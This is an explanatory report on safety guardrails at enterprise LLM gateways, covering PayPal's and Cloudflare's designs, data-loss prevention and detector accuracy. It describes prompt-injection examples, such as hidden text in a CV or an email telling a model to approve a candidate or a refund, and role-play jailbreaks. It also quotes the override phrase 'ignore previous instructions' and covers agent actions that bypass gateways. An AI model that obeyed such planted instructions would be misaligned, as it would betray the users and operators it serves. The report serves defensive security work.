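# Safety guardrails at the enterprise LLM gateway and their place in an AI security loop

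## What an LLM gateway does and what its guardrails look for

An LLM gateway is a service that sits between the applications an organisation's staff and customers use and the large language models (LLMs) those applications call. It handles identity, routing, policy and logging. Companies often run guardrails there too. A guardrail is a check outside the model that allows, blocks, alters or flags a prompt (text sent to the model) or a response (text the model returns). The provider is the company or internal team that runs a model behind the gateway.

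### One question, there and back

When a claims handler at an insurance company asks an internal assistant to summarise a customer's complaint and draft a reply, the assistant, an ordinary application, combines the request with its developers' standing instructions (the system prompt) and the complaint itself, which it fetches from a database. Engineers call this fetching step retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The application's own code could inspect the combined text before sending it to the gateway.

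The assembled prompt then goes to the gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence at the payments company PayPal. The gateway identifies the caller and the requested model, checks whether the caller may use that model, fetches the provider's credential, checks usage and spending limits, and translates the request into the provider's format. A guardrail for prompts belongs somewhere in this sequence, because the gateway is the insurance company's last chance to keep the customer's bank details from reaching an outside provider. The provider may run its own checks when the prompt arrives, but the insurance company does not write those.

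The response also passes through the gateway, but checking it is complicated because models send their answers in small pieces as they produce them, so that the reader sees words immediately. A guardrail can hold the pieces until the answer is complete, which makes the reader wait. If it inspects them as they pass instead, the claims handler may have read half of a bad answer before the guardrail detects the problem. Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, favour inspecting the pieces as they pass, with the power to mask part of an answer or cut it off midway.

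Some assistants are also agents, which are models that can call tools, for instance to search the claims database or send the reply. Tool calls and their results are text, so a guardrail can inspect them too if they cross the gateway, but many of an agent's actions do not. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) counts 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including starting another program on the same machine and opening a network connection directly. By its analysis, the simplest gateway in front of an agent's tools is guaranteed to check only one of the 15 paths, and the most thorough gateway design is guaranteed to check three.

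### Why companies share one gateway

An application can also call a provider directly, which works well enough for one team with one model. Sasidharan and colleagues list four problems that arise when thousands of engineers do this. Each application holds its own long-lived vendor keys, and nobody has a single place to revoke them or trace a call to a person. Code written for one vendor's format needs changes before it can use another vendor's model. Spending accrues separately on each key, with no organisation-wide budget. Each team also handles logging, limits and data protection in its own way, so the security department has no common view of the traffic.

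Only the last of these has much to do with guardrails, which suggests that companies adopt gateways largely to manage keys, formats and bills, and add guardrails there because the traffic already passes through. The gateway is still a good place for them, because a security team can write a rule once and apply it to every application behind the gateway, including those whose developers never thought about the problem, and the logs share one format.

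One drawback of a shared gateway is that its rules are applied to text, often with little information about what the text is for. A question about explosives may be routine from a quarry's safety office but concerning from a visitor to a shop's chatbot. A single rule for both will be too strict for the quarry or too lax for the shop, so the gateway needs policies that vary by application. PayPal's engineers, for instance, set data-protection policy for each use case.

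### What guardrails screen for

Products differ in what they cover, but the same categories recur. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026) lists 17 products. Amazon's covers banned words, denied topics, personal data, attacks in prompts, and claims that a source document doesn't support. The index relies heavily on vendors' own descriptions, so it is a guide to what the products offer but not evidence of how well they work.

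| Category | An example | Where a guardrail looks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data and secrets | An employee pastes in a spreadsheet with customers' card numbers, or code with a password in it | Both |
| Prompt injection | A job applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate | Mainly the prompt, including fetched documents and tool results |
| Jailbreak | A user asks the model to play an auditor, then asks the "auditor" how to build a bomb | The prompt, and the response for signs that it worked |
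| Harmful content | A user asks for a message that will frighten a colleague | Both |
| Forbidden topics | A customer asks a bank's help assistant which shares to buy | Both |
| Unsafe or unsupported output | A reply promises a refund that no company document mentions, or contains code that would wipe a database | The response |

A guardrail's detector decides whether text matches a category. A pattern rule can find a card number because it has a fixed format, but the code name of an unannounced product has no such format. *SafeGPT* (2026), a design for a guardrail on both prompts and responses, therefore adds two further steps for prompts. A language-analysis model uses the surrounding words to pick out names and identifiers, and another step compares the prompt's meaning with the company's internal documents. Data-loss prevention (DLP) is the practice of finding sensitive data in traffic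 and blocking, masking or replacing it before it leaves the organisation.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes the weakness to applications joining untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. The example of the hidden text in the CV comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Specialists call this kind indirect because the applicant never touches the recruiter's system and only writes text that it later reads.

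A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its rules forbid. People often use "jailbreak" and "injection" loosely, and the two attacks can look alike, but they differ in who is to blame. The suspect in a jailbreak is the user, whom the gateway has already identified, whereas NIST notes that the user is in many cases the victim of an indirect injection. A company that suspends the account behind every flagged prompt would therefore punish the recruiter for what the applicant did.

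To detect unsupported output, a guardrail needs a source to compare the answer with. For example, if the application has retrieved a company's refund policy, a detector can check whether the reply follows from it. Without a source, the detector can examine only the answer itself, and a confident false sentence reads much like a true one.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the risks to LLM applications with the help of hundreds of practitioners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the August 2026 list puts prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and misinformation seventh. OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not make the top ten if the ranking were based on recorded incidents alone. Its explanation is that teams defend hard against injection,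 so fewer clear cases become public. That may be right, but the low count could also simply mean that such attacks are still rare in most companies' traffic. Practitioners' concern about disclosure of sensitive information, by contrast, closely matches the recorded incidents.

### What happens when a detector fires

Suppose the claims handler's prompt contains the customer's name and bank account number. The guardrail's mildest response is to allow the prompt. It can also flag the prompt, which lets it through but leaves a record or an alert for someone to read. It can mask the account number, so that the model receives a blank or a label instead, or replace the number with a stand-in that the gateway later turns back into the original. Finally, it can block the request, or stop and ask the handler to confirm it or a reviewer to approve it.

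The choice depends on the task as much as on the danger. Masking suits the summary, which does not need the account number, but it doesn't suit the letter, which would open with a label instead of the customer's name. A reversible stand-in works better there. Red Hat, a software company, also lists routing, in which the guardrail sends the request elsewhere, such as to a more tightly controlled process.

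Of the actions a gateway can take, blocking does the most harm when it is a mistake. Shire and Kim (2026) compare it with a model's refusal in *PIDS-Bench*, a test of prompt-injection detectors. After a refusal, a user can sometimes rephrase or explain and get an answer, but a blocked prompt never reaches the model.

### How a guardrail differs from training and from a system prompt

Models also tend to decline dangerous requests without any guardrail, because their developers train them to. A company that buys access through a gateway usually cannot change that training, but it can change the system prompt, where its own developers might write "never give investment advice". Adding such an instruction costs almost nothing, and it often works in ordinary use.

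But a system prompt is only more text in the model's input. David C argues that an LLM has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the developer's rule and the attacker's hidden sentence. Engineers fixed a similar flaw in databases, called SQL injection, by making the database treat user input strictly as data. David C doubts that anyone will find an equally complete fix for LLMs.

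A guardrail is a separate program, so its decision can stand even when an attacker has manipulated the model. But many detectors are themselves language models, and NIST warns that attackers can target them too and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Pattern rules avoid that weakness, but a rule that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" misses the same instruction in other words. David C advises wariness of pattern rules in general.

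Much of this vocabulary comes from vendors. Red Hat, which sells AI software, uses "guardrail" broadly enough to include limits on which tools an agent may use. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues, who work at the security vendor NeuralTrust, define guardrails narrowly, as constraints on what a model may do, and cite NeuralTrust's own product page for "AI gateway". Their narrow definitions leave a gap that their proposed new kind of firewall fills. These commercial interests don't make the definitions wrong, and NIST, which has no product to sell, defines attacks in much the same way on the main points. But two vendors that claim to cover "guardrails" can mean quite different things. David C also warns about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and recommends vendors who can explain how they reduce it.

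### How many alarms are real

Recall and the false positive rate describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real attacks it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Vendors and researchers often report a recall of 95% with a false positive rate of 1%, which makes a detector sound nearly always right.

If a gateway carries 1,000,000 requests a day and 100 of them are attacks, the detector catches 95 of the attacks and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 10,000. An analyst who opens one of the day's alarms therefore has less than a 1 in 100 chance of finding an attack.

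| False positive rate | Real attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Statisticians call the last column precision. If *p* is the share of requests that are attacks (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, nearly all requests are harmless, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Perfect recall would barely help. Even if the guardrail caught all 100 attacks, a 1% false positive rate would mean that just under 1% of alarms were real. Almost all the possible improvement in precision has to come from lowering the false positive rate.

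The figure of 100 attacks is an assumption, and a company will seldom know its own figure. For that reason, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through a similar calculation for defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible base rates. The base rate also differs by category. If 2% of requests contained personal data, as is plausible at an insurance company, the same detector would raise about 19,000 true alarms and 9,800 false ones. About two in three alarms would be right, so the detector can be useful for data-loss prevention even though the same accuracy is far too low for rare attacks.

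Catching 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1% is realistic on a favourable test. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) examined small models built for quick decisions, using attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players wrote prompt injections. With the false positive rate set at 1%, three of the five larger models caught between 96% and 99% of attacks. But the test had only 150 harmless queries, so a 1% rate amounts to one or two of them, which is weak evidence for how many would be wrongly flagged in a million.

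Detectors do much worse on less familiar material. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested several on a mixture of test sets deliberately shifted away from the usual conditions. At the same 1% false positive rate, they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks, and the paper concludes that none of them could support automatic blocking on that material. If a detector caught 12.5% of attacks in the worked example, about one alarm in 800 would be real.

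Detectors can also miss attacks or flag too many harmless prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two off-the-shelf products for prompt injection. ProtectAI's flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which would mean more than 800,000 false alarms a day on the imaginary gateway. Deepset's product would look excellent if only its recall were reported.

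Shire and Kim show the same collapse in a detector that scores very well on the usual measure. When one input in ten was an attack, 89% of its alarms were real. When one in 1,000 was an attack, the figure fell to 7%, and the worked example assumes attacks are ten times rarer still. They also found that false alarms were unevenly distributed. The detector flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security topics that they drew from public collections. A company's security staff write such prompts, so a badly tuned guardrail would get in the way of the people who look after it.

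The detector also flagged many of those harmless prompts with near certainty, so raising the alarm threshold would not prevent those false alarms. If a second detector had the same recall and false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first one's, running it on the first one's alarms would raise the share of real alarms from under 1% to about 47%. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because two detectors trained on similar examples will probably both wrongly flag the same security memo.

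Detectors that monitor agents also raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied detectors that examine an agent's whole course of action, not just one prompt. With attacks in 2% of cases, far more than a gateway is likely to see, one detector raised about twelve false alerts for every true one. With attacks in 0.1% of cases, by the paper's calculation, only four of its alerts in a thousand would be real.

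The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. *PromptShield* (2025) examined an earlier detector that caught 22.8% of attacks while blocking 3% of harmless use, and doubted that any model provider would want it. If the same detector only wrote log entries, its false alarms would not disturb users. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* argues that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm prompts a call back to the customer before a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls. It also suggests checking only at such high-value moments, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share of the traffic. For the claims assistant, that would mean a light check on each summary and a strict one before any payment.

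### From alarms to a security loop

Even a good detector misses a few attacks and raises many alarms that are mostly false, and someone has to deal with both. NIST's list of defences includes monitoring and response after a system goes live, from banning malicious users to repairing the weakness that let an attack succeed. David C advises logging enough to spot an attacker's early failures, since most attackers will need several tries. The security loop is the cycle of screening, monitoring, response, repair and retesting, in which each incident changes the defences. Eight cases help show how much of this work screening can do and how much falls to the rest of the loop: PayPal's gateway, a screening classifier at Cloudflare, a heavily tested filter from Anthropic, a mathematical result about filters that stand outside the model, a flaw called EchoLeak that exposed company data, a year of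 attacks on the gateway product LiteLLM, Cisco's system for turning new attacks into new filters, and the incident response framework of the industry coalition CoSAI.

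## PayPal's gateway: one entry point for more than 100 models

In September 2026, PayPal's gateway served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses, including live voice support for customers. Sasidharan and colleagues, who built it, report millions of requests and about 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day across more than 100 models. They put its availability at 99.999%, which would mean about five minutes of downtime a year, though all these figures are PayPal's own.

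PayPal's engineers first tried an off-the-shelf product to bring scattered keys, formats and spending under control. Its basic routing worked, but at the time it could not handle live voice traffic, account for a caller's place in the organisation, or enforce user and department budgets. Hundreds of applications were already running, so the engineers also ruled out any plan that required every team to change its code. They put a new proxy, a program that relays traffic, in front of the old service and moved functions to it one at a time.

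### The path of one request

Suppose an engineer at PayPal wants to use Google's Gemini with a coding tool that can write requests only in Anthropic's format.

1. The tool sends its request with an internal credential, in this case a personal access token that identifies the engineer. It never holds a Google key. Business applications have credentials of their own, so the gateway attributes their usage to the application and not to a person.
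2. The gateway waits for the whole request, because the name of the model is in the body. It then authenticates the engineer and looks up the model in a registry, a catalogue of each model's names, locations, prices and accepted formats.
3. It checks whether the engineer may use that model. A rule can name a senior manager and so cover everyone below that manager, which means that a team that changes departments comes under the new department's rules without anyone editing them. An engineer without access gets the same "not found" error as for a model that doesn't exist, so the error does not reveal unreleased models.
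4. It obtains a credential for the provider, which it uses on the engineer's behalf and never passes back. It also checks spending and rate limits.
5. A translator inside the proxy converts the request into the provider's format and the proxy sends it.
6. As the answer arrives in pieces, the translator converts each piece back into Anthropic's format and picks up the token counts.
7. When the answer ends, the gateway works out the cost, adds it to the engineer's spending and writes a usage record.

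A control service outside the proxy makes the decisions that require looking something up, such as identity and budget checks. The translator runs inside the proxy because one response can arrive in thousands of pieces, and sending each piece to another program would slow it down. So by default, no outside check delays the response.

Step 4 keeps provider keys out of hundreds of applications by concentrating access to them in one place. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the gateway a valuable target, and the attacks on LiteLLM show that this danger is real.

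### One policy for many providers

PayPal's translator converts each format into and out of one common internal format, so adding a format takes only one new piece of software. If the gateway had a separate converter for each direction between two formats, *n* formats would need *n*(*n* − 1) converters. Five formats would need 20, and a sixth would add ten more.

The common format lets a request go to any model the policy allows, without changes to the application. The policy depends on the registry because the gateway decides on access and budget before it translates the request. Each model in the registry has a permanent identifier and a set of tags, such as its vendor, its family, or whether its weights are open. An administrator can write one monthly spending cap for every model tagged "frontier", whether from Anthropic or Google. The cap covers any new model with that tag within one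 publication cycle.

Some traffic never passes through the common format. If the application and the provider use the same format, the gateway normally forwards the content unchanged. If only the outer wrapper differs, it rewrites the wrapper and leaves the messages alone. Both shortcuts preserve vendor-specific fields that a full translation might drop. A content check attached to the common format would miss this traffic, so it makes sense that PayPal's data checks come earlier, on the control path.

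Providers keep adding fields. Gemini, for example, attaches a signature to each tool call and expects it back on the next turn, but some coding tools discard fields they don't recognise. The gateway therefore encodes the signature in the call's identifier, which the tools have to return. It also counts and reports request fields that the translator can't classify. This helps security teams too, because a new field could carry text that no guardrail inspects yet.

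### Finding sensitive data

Prompts at a payments company can contain card numbers, addresses and dates of birth. For applications whose data classification requires it, PayPal's gateway runs a data-loss prevention layer that combines pattern rules with a model trained to detect sensitive data. The layer includes a model because whether a number is sensitive can depend on the surrounding text. Both the rules and the model run inside PayPal's network, so the inspection itself doesn't expose the data to an outside company.

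Sasidharan and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this layer. They say only that its accuracy varies by type of data, and that it reduces exposure but isn't guaranteed to catch everything. Tests of other detectors give some idea of how much accuracy can vary.

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared detectors on tidy text and on messy text with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. Presidio, an open-source tool that uses pattern rules for structured data, found every date of birth and US Social Security number in both, but its recall on card numbers fell from 90% in the tidy text to 70% in the messy text. A small language model found every card number in the tidy text but only 54% in the messy text, largely because it labelled the others as Social Security numbers. These scores are generous because a detector got credit for finding any part of an item, even though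 masking half a card number gives little protection.

Pattern rules do far worse on information without a fixed format. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test of personal-data detection, Presidio detected 7% of the most sensitive items, while the general-purpose models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 74% and 77%. This supports PayPal's decision to pair rules with a model, though it doesn't show how well PayPal's own pair performs.

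A company also cannot assume that a commercial service will handle the easy categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on 1,773 hand-annotated documents. Presidio caught 97% of the documents containing a Social Security number, Google's service 93%, Amazon's 77%, and Microsoft's 70%.

Recall also depends heavily on what the testers count as sensitive. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, set several detectors to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of real chatbot conversations in each category. Their own detector, built at Cisco, then caught 98% of card numbers in one test set, against 69% and 57% for two rivals. But they had relabelled the test set under their own definitions, which require some supporting context. For the same output, their detector's recall on Social Security numbers was 92% under the new labels and 24% under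 the original ones, many of which marked bare strings of characters that nothing in the sentence identified. A payments company may well want to stop an unexplained nine-digit number, so neither set of labels is obviously right for it.

A company without its own detection model can download OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on a laptop and labels eight categories of private data. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can miss uncommon names and new kinds of password or key, and can mask harmless strings that look like secrets. The model card warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity or compliance and recommends keeping human review in sensitive fields such as finance. Changing what the model labels as private requires further training, so it helps to have a separate policy that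 determines what to do with a detection, as PayPal does.

### Blocking, redacting and replacing

For each application, PayPal can block requests that contain sensitive data, redact the data (mask or remove it), or pseudonymise it. Pseudonymisation here means reversibly replacing the data with surrogates, which are realistic substitutes in the same format.

Redaction can remove information the model needs. Uber's *Navigating the LLM Landscape* (2024), an account of an earlier company gateway, gives the example of a user asking who George Washington is. Uber's gateway replaced the name with a numbered label, so the model received a question about "ANONYMIZED_NAME_0". A question about Abraham Lincoln became the same text, so a cache could return an answer about the wrong president.

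Sasidharan and colleagues point to a similar problem with dates, because a model cannot apply an age rule to a masked date. Suppose a support assistant must decide whether a customer is 18 and may open an account. The customer was born on 14 March 2009, and the prompt gives today's date as 1 December 2026.

| What the gateway does | Birth date the model sees | "Today" in the prompt | Age the model should calculate |
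|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 March 2009 | 1 December 2026 | 17 |
| Masks the birth date | None | 1 December 2026 | Cannot tell |
| Substitutes an unrelated date | 22 August 1971 | 1 December 2026 | 55 |
| Moves the birth date back 1,000 days | 18 June 2006 | 1 December 2026 | 20 |
| Moves both dates back 1,000 days | 18 June 2006 | 6 March 2024 | 17 |

The surrogate in the third row keeps the format, so the prompt reads naturally and any software that expects a date will accept it. But the answer is wrong with no sign of the error, whereas masking at least gives the model a reason to return that the age can't be determined. Restoring the original date can also make the answer contradict itself, because the support agent may read that a customer born on 14 March 2009 is 55 and eligible to open an account.

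Moving every date by the same amount preserves their order and the gaps between them. It preserves a customer's age only if "today" moves too. Even then the age can be wrong, because some 18-year periods contain four leap days and others five. After the same 1,000-day shift, a customer whose eighteenth birthday was 1 December 2026 would appear to turn 18 the next day, so the assistant would turn the customer away.

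*Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) measured these effects on 97 documents, each with two dates. Disguising each date independently kept the two in the right order in only 54% of documents, and the model never calculated a correct further date from them. Shifting both dates by the same amount always preserved their order, and 98% of calculated dates were correct, but the model correctly placed dates in the past or future in only 5% of cases, compared with 73% for the undisguised text. Shifting the stated current date as well raised that figure to 77%. The test used a small model, so the exact percentages may not apply to the models PayPal uses, but the arithmetic behind them will.

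Sasidharan and colleagues do not explain how PayPal's gateway chooses a surrogate date, so it is unclear which row of the table applies to it. For an age check, it is probably safest for the application to calculate the age itself and send the model only "under 18".

Surrogates do better where the model needs only a plausible name or number. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compared about 1,100 prompts with their originals using a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Surrogates scored 95% and labelled blanks 82%, but a prompt with the wrong birth date would also score well, because it is about the same thing as the original.

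Restoring the originals has limits too, because software can replace only the surrogates that a model repeats exactly. In one of Elmahallawy and colleagues' examples, the surrogate for a customer called Richmond was Samantha. The gateway-like software put the right name back in the answer but left the "her" that the model had written for Samantha. PayPal's gateway keeps the list of originals only until the request ends, which limits what a thief could find. But if the application resends the conversation with the next question, the detector has to find all the same values again.

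### When a check breaks

Any part of a gateway can fail, so its designers have to decide beforehand what happens to the request when one does. PayPal uses both failing closed, which stops the request, and failing open, which lets it through.

| What breaks | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The control service, which handles identity and policy | Rejects the request |
| The access check | Denies access |
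| The data-protection check | Does not send the request |
| The spending check | Rejects the request if the budget is in force, or only logs the error in shadow mode |
| The metrics service | Carries on as normal |
| An update to the policy | Keeps the last version that worked |
| The configuration at start-up | Refuses to start |
| The caller's connection, partway through an answer | Still writes the usage record |

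Sasidharan and colleagues argue that an access or data rule is meaningless if it quietly stops applying during an outage, but that a fault in the monitoring should never stop people's work. A gap in a graph of response times is a nuisance, whereas the company can't recall a card number once it has reached a provider. If the data check let requests through when it failed, attackers would also have a reason to crash or overload it.

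If the gateway fails closed, a broken detector takes down every application that depends on it. PayPal reduces this risk during updates by starting a full set of new control services before it stops the old ones.

Failing closed helps only when the gateway can detect the failure. If the detector runs normally but misses a card number, the gateway treats the check as complete and sends the request.

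### Trying a rule before enforcing it

A faulty rule can also stop people's work, even when the software runs properly. PayPal therefore starts new budgets in shadow mode, in which the gateway applies a rule to real traffic and records the result without blocking anyone. This is especially important at PayPal because a new budget counts spending from earlier in the same period. If an administrator set a monthly cap of $200 on the 20th and enforced it immediately, everyone who had already spent $200 that month would lose access. Administrators can also test a draft rule against current usage before switching it on.

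Sasidharan and colleagues describe shadow mode for budgets and for pilots, which are trials of new models or rules with small groups. It would also suit a new data detector, since the security team could count the false alarms before they disrupted anyone. But the new detector would only record its decisions during the trial, so the sensitive data it found would still leave the company unless an older detector running alongside it caught the data, a risk that a budget trial doesn't have.

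The gateway distributes its rules in numbered versions. Each running copy of the gateway checks for a new version and loads it without restarting. Administrators can see both the saved version and the one the gateway is enforcing, so they don't mistake a saved change for an active one. When the engineers replaced the software that evaluates the rules, they ran the old and new software side by side and checked that their decisions matched.

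Some changes to a department's spending caps need approval from a central administrator, and administrators can't approve their own requests. The gateway can tie the approval to the exact text the administrator reviewed, so nobody can edit it afterwards. Every policy change goes into an activity log that administrators can add to but not rewrite.

A separate usage record covers the requests themselves. The first version sent its entries through an in-memory queue and silently lost some of them, for instance when the queue filled up or a user disconnected early. The engineers moved the record to the proxy's access log, which has an entry for every request, including those the gateway rejects. A crash can still destroy a few seconds of entries. Each entry lists the caller, application, model, tokens, cost and outcome. The gateway generates the request's identifier itself so that a caller can't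 forge one.

After a suspected leak, an investigator could use these records to find out who called which model and when. The listed fields do not include the prompt or the response, so the investigator could not tell from the usage record alone what leaked. The gateway logs data-protection events separately, but it would not have logged a detection if the detector missed the data. Keeping the full text would help the investigator, but it would also create a large new store of sensitive data.

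### How much time the gateway adds

Sasidharan and colleagues measured the delay the gateway adds, using simulated users and a simulated provider that always replied in 110 milliseconds. The median added delay was 4 milliseconds, and in the main test it was 11 milliseconds or less for 99% of requests. Doubling the load to about 2,260 requests a second made no difference, and no request failed. The busiest single application at PayPal has reached 60,000 requests a minute, or 1,000 a second.

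This is a good result for the steps tested, which were authenticating the caller, finding the model, obtaining the credential and rewriting the request. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could check identity from memory. The timing stopped when the provider began to reply, so it excludes the time spent translating the reply. The engineers did not test the gateway near its limit, and they note that the delay in production depends on which features an application uses.

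The data check is one of those features, and it probably takes much longer than everything in the test. Hsu and Berlin timed four detection models on short, medium and long chatbot inputs, using a powerful graphics processor. The median times ranged from 20 to 174 milliseconds, roughly 5 to 40 times the gateway's median delay. Longer prompts take longer to check. Uber's first detector added several seconds to prompts of a few thousand tokens, before a faster model cut the delay by more than 80%. PayPal's prompts may be longer still. If the gateway handled ten million requests a day, 200 billion tokens would average 20,000 per request, including the answers.

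An engineer waiting half a minute for a coding assistant would hardly notice an extra 100 milliseconds, but the same delay matters more in a voice call. For voice, the gateway forwards each fragment of audio as it arrives, without holding it for inspection, and Sasidharan and colleagues describe no data screening on that path.

### What the gateway does not screen for

PayPal's gateway screens content chiefly for personal and payment data, and only in the applications that require it. The design includes no detector for prompt injection, jailbreaks or harmful content, which require a different kind of classifier, such as Cloudflare's. The engineers say they are still working on "further safety and quality controls" and on extending identity checks, policy and audit to agents and their tool calls.

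A customer's email to the support assistant could therefore contain a hidden instruction to approve a refund and still pass every check described here. The application has a valid credential and permission to use the model, and the email contains no card number for the data check to find.

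## Cloudflare's guardrails: how a classifier screens prompts and responses

Cloudflare, which runs networks and security services for websites, sells an LLM gateway that screens for many things that PayPal's does not. *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway* (2025) announced its guardrails in February 2025. They run on Llama Guard, a family of language models that Meta trained to judge whether prompts and responses are safe. *Usage considerations*, a Cloudflare documentation page from August 2026, lists the version the company launched with, Llama Guard 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The main addition is Prompt Guard 2, a far smaller Meta model that Cloudflare uses to detect prompt injection. It would check a customer's email that hides an instruction to approve a refund, though it might not catch the instruction.

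### From a prompt to a verdict

In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao gives the example of a user who asks an OpenAI model, "Teach me how to steal company data without being detected". The gateway holds the request and sends the text to Llama Guard, which returns "unsafe" for category S2, non-violent crimes. The customer has set that category to "block", so the user gets an error message and OpenAI never receives the prompt. If a prompt passes, the gateway forwards it and then checks the model's answer with the same classifier.

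Llama Guard classifies a conversation by generating text, as any language model does. Its input contains an instruction to judge safety, a list of hazard categories and the conversation. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with a category code. If the input includes earlier turns, the classifier can treat "How much would I need?" differently after a question about paint than after one about poison.

Cloudflare uses 13 of Llama Guard's categories, from violent crimes to elections, and adds one for prompt injection. Customers choose whether to ignore, flag or block each category, with separate settings for prompts and responses. For example, a bank could ignore "specialized advice" in prompts but block it in responses. The bank's customers could then ask about shares, and the gateway would block only answers that recommended shares.

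The verdict also has a number behind it. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each candidate, so software can calculate a score:

score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderators, measures guard models' confidence this way. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.27 and "safe" 0.63, the score is 0.30. A detector flags the text when the score reaches a threshold. A guard model normally picks the more likely word, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

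### What moving the threshold does

A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts and flags more harmless ones. Here are four prompts from a company's staff, with invented scores.

| Prompt | Harmful? | Score | Flagged at 0.3 | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Teach me how to steal company data" | Yes | 0.97 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "How do thieves get data out unnoticed?", from a security analyst | No | 0.71 | Yes | Yes | No |
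| "I'm joining a competitor. How can I take our client list quietly?" | Yes | 0.62 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "How do I copy my photos off my work laptop?" | No | 0.34 | Yes | No | No |

At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier misses the prompt from the employee who wants the client list. A threshold of 0.5 catches that prompt but also flags the analyst's harmless question, which has a higher score. No threshold classifies all four prompts correctly, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, and only a better classifier could separate them.

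Shire and Kim found the same problem when they tried every threshold on injection detectors they had trained. They wanted an F1 score of at least 0.95 on ordinary test prompts and a false positive rate of at most 10% on harmless security prompts from public collections. F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are. No threshold met both targets, and the best settings still flagged 23% to 28% of the harmless prompts. When they trained one detector five times from different random starting points, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. A company should therefore choose its threshold again whenever the vendor updates the classifier.

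Cloudflare's AI Gateway lets customers choose an action for each category but not adjust a threshold. A sister product, AI Security for Apps, screens requests arriving at a company's website and gives customers a score. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a scale from 1 to 99, where lower scores are more suspicious. Blocking every prompt below 50 is strict, while blocking only those below 20 lets subtler attacks through. Cloudflare advises starting with a rule that only logs, which is equivalent to shadow mode, then reading the prompts it catches and adjusting the threshold before switching to blocking. Customers can also combine signals. For example, they can block a suspicious prompt only if it probably comes from a bot, which avoids blocking legitimate human users but also lets through malicious prompts from humans.

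Other products can't be adjusted as finely. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, had to convert their outputs to a common scale because Google's Model Armor returns only four levels, Lakera Guard five and Microsoft's Azure service eight. An operator who wants a false positive rate of 1% has to accept whatever rate the nearest level gives.

Published results can make this choice look easier than it is. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports recall at a 1% false positive rate, and notes that each threshold was set using the same harmless examples used for testing. A company has to pick its threshold in advance, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

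### Before, during and after the model call

Cloudflare estimates that a Llama Guard check typically adds about 500 milliseconds to a request, and more to a long one. How noticeable this delay is to the user depends on when the check runs. Suppose a model produces its first word after 1 second, its first full sentence after 1.5 seconds and its complete answer after 10 seconds.

| What the gateway checks | When the reader sees the first word | What the check can still prevent |
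|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 second | Nothing |
| The prompt, before the model call | 1.5 seconds | The prompt reaching the provider |
| The prompt, while the model works | 1 second | The answer reaching the reader |
| Each sentence of the answer, as the model writes | 2 seconds | The flagged sentence and everything after it |
| The complete answer | 10.5 seconds | Any of the answer reaching the reader |
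| The prompt before the call and the complete answer | 11 seconds | Both the prompt reaching the provider and the answer reaching the reader |

In this example, checking the prompt while the model works adds no delay, because the check finishes before the model produces its first word. But the provider has already received the prompt, which is too late for data-loss prevention, and the company pays for an answer it may discard. LangWatch, a vendor whose gateway can run checks before the call, points out that a prompt blocked at that stage incurs no model usage charges.

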